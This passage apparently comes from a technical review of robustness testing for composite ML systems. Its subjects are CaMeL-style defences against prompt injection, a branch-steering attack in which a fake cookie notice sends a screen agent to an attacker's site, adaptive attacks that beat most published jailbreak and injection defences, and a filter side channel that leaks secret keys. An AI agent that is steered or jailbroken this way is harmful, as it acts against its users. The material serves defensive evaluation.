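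The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In the researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The coordinator must therefore write something like "send the attached content to the attached recipient" and pass both values as variables, which keep their labels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL. Without it, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

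CaMeL therefore had almost nothing to prevent when tested with the newest models. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale adaptive testing has broken every leading model tried. An effect rule is most useful against attacks that no benchmark yet includes, so results like these probably understate its value.

Stronger models lost less usefulness. On another benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

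### Agents that operate a screen

Effect rules are easiest to write when actions have clear meanings. A call to "send email" names a recipient, which a rule can check. An agent that operates a computer through its screen issues commands such as "click at this position", which might close a window or delete a file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents but left out its policies, because a click's position alone doesn't determine its effect.

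The privileged model has to write a branch in advance for each case that may appear on the screen. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% when allowed five attempts. The paper's claim that CaMeL retains up to 57% of performance therefore holds only if something can recognise which attempt succeeded.

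An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Many plans include a step that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues designed an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this attack branch steering. The first premise fails here because the plan branches on what the screen shows, which the attacker can change.

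They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using other models to check the first model's findings. Neither method stopped all the attacks. Making the models more sensitive to possible attacks also raised false alarms on ordinary pages.

### What the separation costs in time and computation

According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is slow because it writes a program for each task, may have to rewrite it after an error, and calls a second model to read untrusted text. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested two models on AgentDojo and measured averages of 165 and 105 seconds per task with CaMeL, compared with 11 and 14 seconds without a defence. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the benchmark, compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT. All three papers present competing defences, so their developers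 had little reason to make CaMeL run faster.

The overhead also depends on the kind of agent. In the screen experiments, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a FIDES-style planner used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-style planner had to reprocess the whole history at every step, whereas CaMeL's model planned once.

### Joining fixed limits with learned defences

Rules that restrict what a model's output may do still allow some harms, such as a false meeting, a misleading summary or a click on a fake notice. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) argue for combining fixed controls with learned defences that reason about the situation. They add the principles that agents should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Although the framework is a statement of aims rather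 than an experiment, it gives each kind of defence a suitable role.

A learned detector reduces ordinary losses from fraud, and a fixed limit on refunds bounds the loss if the detector fails. Suppose a customer-service agent can refund at most £50 to any customer, and the detector catches 90% of fraudulent requests. The expected loss per attempt is then at most £5. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past the detector 90% of the time, the expected loss can rise to £45, but no wording can raise it above £50.

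A fixed limit works only if it forms an OR combination with the learned component, so that the learned component can't relax the limit. If a model can approve refunds above a £50 limit, it can override that limit, like the language models that close security alerts. DRIFT has a related weakness because it limits tool calls but also relies on a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack more than doubled the rate of successful attacks against DRIFT on all the models tested.

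### Checking an answer with a solver

A fixed rule can also apply to what a model tells the user. For example, a company can check its assistant's answers about leave policy by translating the policy and each answer into logical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true at once. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model can translate a written policy into SMT-LIB, a standard format for solvers, and reports that Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use this approach.

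Let $P$ be the policy, $F$ the facts in the question and $A$ the claim in the answer. If $P$ and $F$ are consistent with each other, there are three possible results:

- If $P\wedge F\wedge\neg A$ can't be true, the answer follows from the policy.
- If $P\wedge F\wedge A$ can't be true, the answer contradicts the policy.
- If both can be true, the policy and the facts don't settle the question.

A sound solver doesn't certify an answer that fails to follow from the formulas. However, the formulas may not mean what the text means. Suppose the policy gives 25 days' leave to employees with more than 12 months' service, and the model translates this as

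$$m\ge 12\ \Rightarrow\ d=25,$$

where $m$ is months of service and $d$ is days of leave. An employee with exactly 12 months' service asks about leave, and the assistant answers "25 days". The solver certifies the answer, and its proof is valid for the formula but not for the policy. The correct translation, with $m>12$, would have left the question unsettled.

*Position* (2026) argues that a language model can safely propose formulas and answers as long as a sound solver makes the final check. If a learned model does the checking instead, the guarantee is only probabilistic. The argument holds for the proof, but the translation could still be wrong. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses language models to translate programs for formal checking, does not claim end-to-end verification because not all the translations have been proved correct.

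An expert can review the translation of a policy once, before the system goes into use. But the system translates each question and answer while it is running, without expert review, and an attacker may have written part of the text. Comparing the solver's verdicts with known answers won't catch every mistake, because a wrong translation can happen to give the same verdict as the right one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on detecting such translations.

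*LEANGUARD* checks an agent's tool calls against a formal policy, using a procedure that its developers have proved correct. A tool call is structured data, so checking it requires translating less ordinary language into formal terms than checking an answer to a user. The guarantee still depends on the formal policy and on trusted information about the system's state.

VERAFI instead adds its translated rules to the model's instructions as guidance. This may improve the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that they follow the rules, because the model can fail to follow them and no solver checks the result.

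### A filter that reveals what it protects

A rule can also leak information through its decisions. Some language-model services block any output that copies text from the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) shows that an attacker can use such a filter to extract private cryptographic keys from the training data, even if the model never memorised them.

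The filter has to compare the output with the training data, so an attacker can infer from a refusal that the output matched something. In a simplified example, the filter blocks any 50 characters in a row that occur in the training data, and the attacker knows the 49 characters before a secret. The attacker can have the model repeat those characters with one guess added, and the guess that triggers the filter is probably right. With 64 possible characters, guessing a 100-character secret one character at a time takes at most 6,400 guesses, compared with up to $64^{100}$ for guessing it all at once.

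The model only has to repeat what the attacker wrote, so training it to memorise less wouldn't help. A more accurate filter would make the leak worse, because each refusal would be more reliable evidence of a match.

The same researchers found another leak in a step before training. Differentially private training provably limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Removing duplicates from the data first invalidated that guarantee, because whether one record stays in the training set can then depend on another record.

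## How to measure the robustness of the whole system

The filter that leaked private keys worked as its designers intended. It would have passed a test that counted how many copied passages it blocked. To find the leak, a tester has to start from an attacker's goal and attack the complete service.

### The test procedure

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give detailed advice on testing defences for learned models. With some additions, it also works for a composite system:

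1. State what harm counts as success for the attacker. For the mail scanner, a malicious file has to reach the inbox, open on the recipient's computer and still do its damage.
2. Fix the false-alarm rate, measured on the assembled system with ordinary traffic.
3. List every component that can change the outcome, including routers, exceptions and whatever handles crashes and timeouts.
4. Attack the whole system with attacks designed for it.
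5. Remove components, singly and in combination, and attack again to find what each contributes.

The first step is part of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. The second step matters because a scanner can detect all malware by blocking every attachment, including the harmless ones.

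The third step is hard for outsiders. Even in the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues had to infer the file-extension rules from what happened to their attachments. An operator can instead read the configuration and trace test files through the system.

In the fourth step, the tester decides what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a defence should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A signature list is a poor secret because experts would need a long time to replace it, and someone with enough queries can often work out what a signature matches. A tester should therefore assume that the attacker has the rules. The key in Gmail's router is a better secret, although changing it requires retraining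 the network.

Random testing can't replace a deliberate attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one on purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose the mail scanner detects 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker modifies them to fool the classifier. The modified files then go through the remaining checks.

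| Stage | Files left | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | 900 | 90% |
| Also still function | 600 | 60% |
| Also pass the rules | 360 | 36% |

A test of the classifier alone would show a 90% success rate for the attack, but 36% of the files evade the whole system. This attacker ignored the rules, which caught 240 of the 600 working files. An attacker who also adapts to the rules gets 540 working files through, or 54% of all files. The risk from a well-informed attacker is therefore higher than the 36% figure suggests, but lower than 90%.

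The result also depends on which files the test starts with. The 1,000 files don't include malware that the scanner missed before any attack. If there were 100 such files and the test included them, the adaptive attacker would get 640 of 1,100 through, or 58%.

The share of malicious files that get through is a good measure of harm if the attacker profits from volume, as spammers do, but a poor one if a single infected computer is enough. An attacker with five different malicious programs, each with an independent 36% chance of getting through, succeeds with at least one 89% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, this rises to 98%.

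### Removing components

The fifth step, which researchers call ablation, is to test the system with a component switched off. The easiest version reuses the same attack files. In the example, switching off the rules lets 600 working files through instead of 360, so the rules appear to reduce the share that gets through by 24 percentage points. Against the adaptive attacker, they reduce the number only from 600 to 540, or 6 points. A tester therefore needs to run a new attack against each version of the system.

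Removing one component at a time can also hide the value of components that back each other up. Suppose two signature lists catch the same 60 files. Removing either makes no difference, so both look useless, but removing both lets 60 more files through. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend tests with combinations of components removed. The mail scanner's four components have only 16 combinations, but 20 components have more than a million, so testers of larger systems have to choose which combinations to test.

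Removing a component while keeping the thresholds fixed shows what that component catches. To decide whether to keep it, an operator should remove it and make the classifier stricter until the system raises as many false alarms as before. If only 520 files passed the stricter classifier alone, the operator would be better off without the rules, even though they catch 60 files at the original threshold.

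Error handling can also change which components contribute most. In SLIFER, signatures contributed more than behaviour analysis when the system let through files that caused crashes, but less when it counted crashes as alarms.

### Why rules defeat gradient attacks without making a system safe

A gradient attack needs a score that responds to small changes, and a signature doesn't provide one. The same problem arises if a rule-based step $g$ prepares the input for a model $f$. By the chain rule,

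$$\frac{d}{dx}f(g(x))=f'(g(x))\,g'(x).$$

If $g$ rounds its input to whole numbers, $g'(x)$ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. The derivative therefore gives the attack program no direction to move in, and the program stops.

Suppose a developer changes a classifier to output only "block" or "pass" instead of a score. Every file gets the same verdict as before, so the set of evasive files and the evasion cost stay the same. But a gradient attack on the new output fails completely. Because of this effect, which Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking, a careless tester would report a large gain in robustness.

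A useful rule blocks some harmful inputs and also hides the gradient. Only the blocking makes the system safer against an attacker who doesn't use gradients.

Some signs of a flawed evaluation are easy to check. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, but in the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre, a 100-step attack did worse than a one-step one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre. The original evaluation included no adaptive attack, gradient-free attack or ablation.

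### How testers get around the rules

One response is to use a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the rule-based step. The tester runs the real step to get its output but uses the surrogate to calculate gradients. For rounding, the surrogate can return its input unchanged, which is usually close enough to show which way to change the input. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) includes a test of this type on a defence that cleans images before classification. For a signature that fires on any two of three strings, a tester could use the number of strings still present, which shows progress before the signature stops firing.

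A surrogate can also be a model trained to imitate the whole system. Gürel and colleagues attacked an imitation of KEMLP and took the results as evidence that KEMLP's robustness didn't come only from gradient masking, though the imitation was a weak substitute for the real pipeline.

Testers can also use queries alone to search for inputs that fool the system. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered input that already fools the system, then reduces the alteration step by step while checking that the input still fools it. The attack needs only the system's final decision, so it doesn't matter whether a rule or a model produced that decision.

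Query attacks can still make a system look safer than it is. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that placing one preprocessing step in front of a classifier made the best query attacks up to seven times less effective. If the system shrinks every image, for instance, many small changes disappear before they reach the model, and the attack wastes queries on them. The paper also presents a way to identify the preprocessing step with a few hundred queries. Attacks that used this knowledge worked as well as they had on the model alone, so the system had seemed more robust only because the attacker didn't know which preprocessing step it used.

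A joint objective makes the search account for all the components at once. For the mail scanner, a tester could look for a working file $x$ that minimises

$$c(x_0,x)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,s(x)-t\big)+\mu\,n(x),$$

where $c$ is the size of the change, $s(x)-t$ is how far the score exceeds the threshold, and $n(x)$ is the number of rules that fire. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ stop the search from fooling the classifier with changes that trigger rules. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* applies this idea to systems that resize images. Its attack exploits the resizing step, the defences around that step and the model together. Most existing defences for resizing turned out to be ineffective once the attack included the model.

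Ignoring part of a system can also make it seem less robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tests a classifier that helps to align equipment in a particle accelerator. The researchers first ran an attack tool that didn't account for how the system normalises or pads its input, then rechecked the results on the deployed pipeline. The first measurement of robustness was 9 to 23 percentage points lower than the rechecked one, because many of the altered inputs broke the rules of the test or no longer fooled the classifier. The rechecked figure may be too high, since an attack that accounts for the preprocessing might find inputs that the first one missed.

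### What a failed attack proves

The true evasion cost $C$ is no higher than the cost of any successful attack. A failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. The detection rate measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate under the best attack, and a lower bound requires a proof, such as a certificate.

A failed transfer attack is particularly weak evidence of robustness, since it may have failed only because the attacker's substitute model differs from the target. In the Gmail study, a retrained router looked much more robust when attackers had only one substitute than when they had many.

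*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found the same problem in systems that use one model to find a face and another to recognise it. Attackers may not know which face detector a system uses, but attacks that applied varied transformations during the search transferred better to systems with other detectors. The failure of earlier attacks had therefore made the risk look smaller than it was.

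A tester can check whether an attack is strong enough by planting a weakness for it to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a copy of the defence that is as similar as possible to the original but contains a known adversarial example. If the attack can't find that example, its failure against the original is weak evidence that the original is robust. For the mail scanner, the tester could add an exception to the copy's rules that clears files with some unusual but harmless property. An attack that never finds the exception probably wouldn't find a real mistake in the rules.

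Much of the skill in measuring robustness is in designing an attack for the specific defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers read each defence's paper and source code for reasons it might fail, then built attacks on those weaknesses. They chose only defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences.

Researchers have had to relearn this lesson for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to produce forbidden material). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested with fixed lists of old attacks or generic search programs. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

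The attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and updating the search. Gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm guided by a language model, or people could drive this loop. Two of the defences clarify for the model what the user wants, by marking trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences, compared with more than 95% of attacks found by adaptive search. A competition with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other.

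The researchers tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well combinations would hold up. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and not how much effort it would take. (They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring program.)

Running several adaptive attacks and reporting the worst result is better than relying on one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does this with two attacks on a defence that distorts the scores an attacker sees. One averages over repeated queries, and the other reverses direction when it stops making progress. The defence did better than two competitors against the stronger attack in each case. But both attacks rely on the scores. A search that uses only final verdicts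 could ignore the distortion, unless the distortion also changed the verdicts.

### Ways of measuring the attacker's effort

The number of changed bytes is easy to count and useful for comparing defences, but the relative size of the change depends on what the tester counts as the input. Three changed bytes are 0.0001% of a three-megabyte file, but 0.2% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. A large change is also not necessarily suspicious, since it may be in a part of the file that never appears on screen.

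A count of queries treats them all as equally expensive. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that queries which the system flags cost more, because operators can slow down or suspend the account that sends them. The researchers redesigned existing attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though often at the price of many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises this by letting the attacker set any ratio between the costs of the two kinds of query. If a flagged query costs $\kappa$ times as much as one that passes, the total cost is

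$$Q=q_{\text{pass}}+\kappa\,q_{\text{flagged}}.$$

The table compares two invented attacks.

| Attack | Queries that pass | Flagged queries | Cost at $\kappa=1$ | Cost at $\kappa=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| B | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 | 14,900 |

Attack A has the lower weighted query count until a flagged query is weighted 11 times as heavily as one that passes. Above that weight, B has the lower count. The right value of $\kappa$ depends on how quickly the operator reacts and how easily the attacker can open new accounts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the first layers of Facebook's spam filter as meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The filter's verdicts also arrive with a delay, so an attacker may not know which attempt caused a block.

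Researchers could express all these costs in money, but they rarely do. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted only expenses. None of the papers measured human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider time more relevant than queries, as the phishing contest suggested. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), who reviewed black-box attacks in *SoK*, also want evaluations to include the time an attack program takes to run on the attacker's own computers. They find that some attacks could succeed notably more often when evaluations include this time.

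Average time per file obscures the work of building the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that finding an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common trace. If a tool takes 200 hours to build and five minutes to run on each file, the average over 10,000 files is about six minutes each. But if every file contains the same trace, a defender can write one signature that catches them all. A test against fixed rules doesn't measure this benefit because the defender can't respond. Testers could measure it by letting analysts add rules between rounds of the attack.

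### The case for testing systems

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should test whole systems, because those are what attackers face. They searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradients and found none. They also examined web pages from a commercial phishing detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group that they analysed by hand, attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

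This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. A successful attacker has no reason to report the method, and the finished file may not show how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new search for incidents. The Gmail study also shows a case in which gradients made an attack easy.

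*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on an evaluation of a widely deployed product, criticizes most research for studying neural networks in isolation. In the doctoral thesis *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems*, Hooda (2025) argues that existing evaluation methods fail when a model is one component of a larger application. Hooda adapts those methods to account for the surrounding components, and also designs systems in which components without machine learning compensate for the model's weaknesses.

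Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies against building robust models. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually lowers accuracy. They also think ordinary security measures can deal with many adversarial attacks.

Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one of accuracy $A-z$, when a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If an error on an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, their comparison can be rearranged to show that the robust model is worthwhile, ignoring training costs, when

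$$z<\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}.$$

With $A=95\%$, $p=1\%$ and $k=1$, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust models often lose more, which supports the advice of Raff and colleagues. But the limit rises to 8.7 points at $k=10$ and 48 points at $k=100$, and they accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their advice is therefore sound for companies that face few attacks or attacks that cost them little, but much less so for a bank or a mail provider.

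Rules change this calculation by stopping some attacks before the model's error matters. In the worked example, they stop 40% of the working files from the attacker who ignores the rules, which lowers the acceptable loss of accuracy at $k=1$ from 0.95 points to 0.57. They stop only 10% from the adaptive attacker, so the acceptable loss is 0.86 points. A company that uses the 0.57-point limit against an adaptive attacker could wrongly reject a robust model.

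### The case for testing components

Component tests take less time and money than tests of the whole system, and other researchers can repeat them. A published model stays the same, and researchers can run it millions of times. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that it is hard to find a real system open to research or to build a realistic imitation. Google changed Gmail's router after the study, so nobody can repeat the original attack on it.

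Repeatability matters because small differences in method can change the result. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that developers of new gradient attacks had compared them with older ones under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model, which made the evaluations too optimistic. They provide a standard framework that runs every attack under the same conditions. Such conditions would be very hard to arrange on a commercial mail service.

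Testing each component separately also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If a malicious PDF reaches the inbox, the signatures, the router, the parser or an exception could be responsible. If engineers test Magika alone and find that changing 13 bytes fools it, they know which component to fix.

How far a robustness result for one component applies to the whole system depends on how the components are combined. In an OR combination with fixed thresholds, where any component can raise the alarm, the system is at least as hard to evade as each component, so a proof of robustness for one component also holds for the system. This isn't true in an AND combination, where every component must raise the alarm, or when an override can cancel the component's alarm. A component's failure is less reliable evidence about the system, because another component may catch the attack. For example,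 altered stop signs have fooled detectors without making a car run the sign.

It makes sense to test components after every change and the whole system before each major release. The system test should report two results, one for an attacker who ignores the rules and one for an attacker who adapts to them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues think tests against attackers who don't know the defence are of very limited use. In the worked example, the 36% figure is more relevant on the first view and the 54% figure on the second. If operators report both figures, they don't have to guess which kind of attacker they will face.

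### Rating composite models

A different line of research rates combinations of models by how stable and fair their answers are. *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*, which Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues presented at a planning conference in 2026, describes one such method. Its example is a system that judges the sentiment of a text in two stages. The first stage may translate the text into Spanish or Danish and back, which can change how the second stage scores it. The second stage uses one of several sentiment analysers, including TextBlob, which works from a word list.

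A planning program tries different combinations on random batches of data and learns which earns the highest reward:

$$R=\eta_1\,\text{ATE}-\eta_2\,\text{WRS}-\eta_3\,\text{DIE}-\eta_4\,\text{Cost}.$$

ATE measures how strongly the output responds to what should affect it, such as the emotion a sentence expresses. WRS measures differences between groups, such as between texts that address a man and texts that address a woman. It adds 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points for differences that are statistically significant at the 95%, 70% and 60% levels, so the worst score is 2.4. DIE measures how far a protected attribute, such as gender, distorts the estimate of ATE. The weights $\eta_1$ to $\eta_4$ reflect the user's priorities.

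Lakkaraju and colleagues note that individually robust models can form a less reliable system when one feeds another, so the planner evaluates whole sequences of models. In both tasks with real text, its first choice was TextBlob with no translation.

These ratings average over random batches, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker, who looks for the worst input. The reward can use other measures, so a tester could replace WRS with the share of adaptive attacks that succeed. The planner would then have to run a new attack on every combination it tried, whereas the published experiments used precomputed predictions to avoid even rerunning the models.
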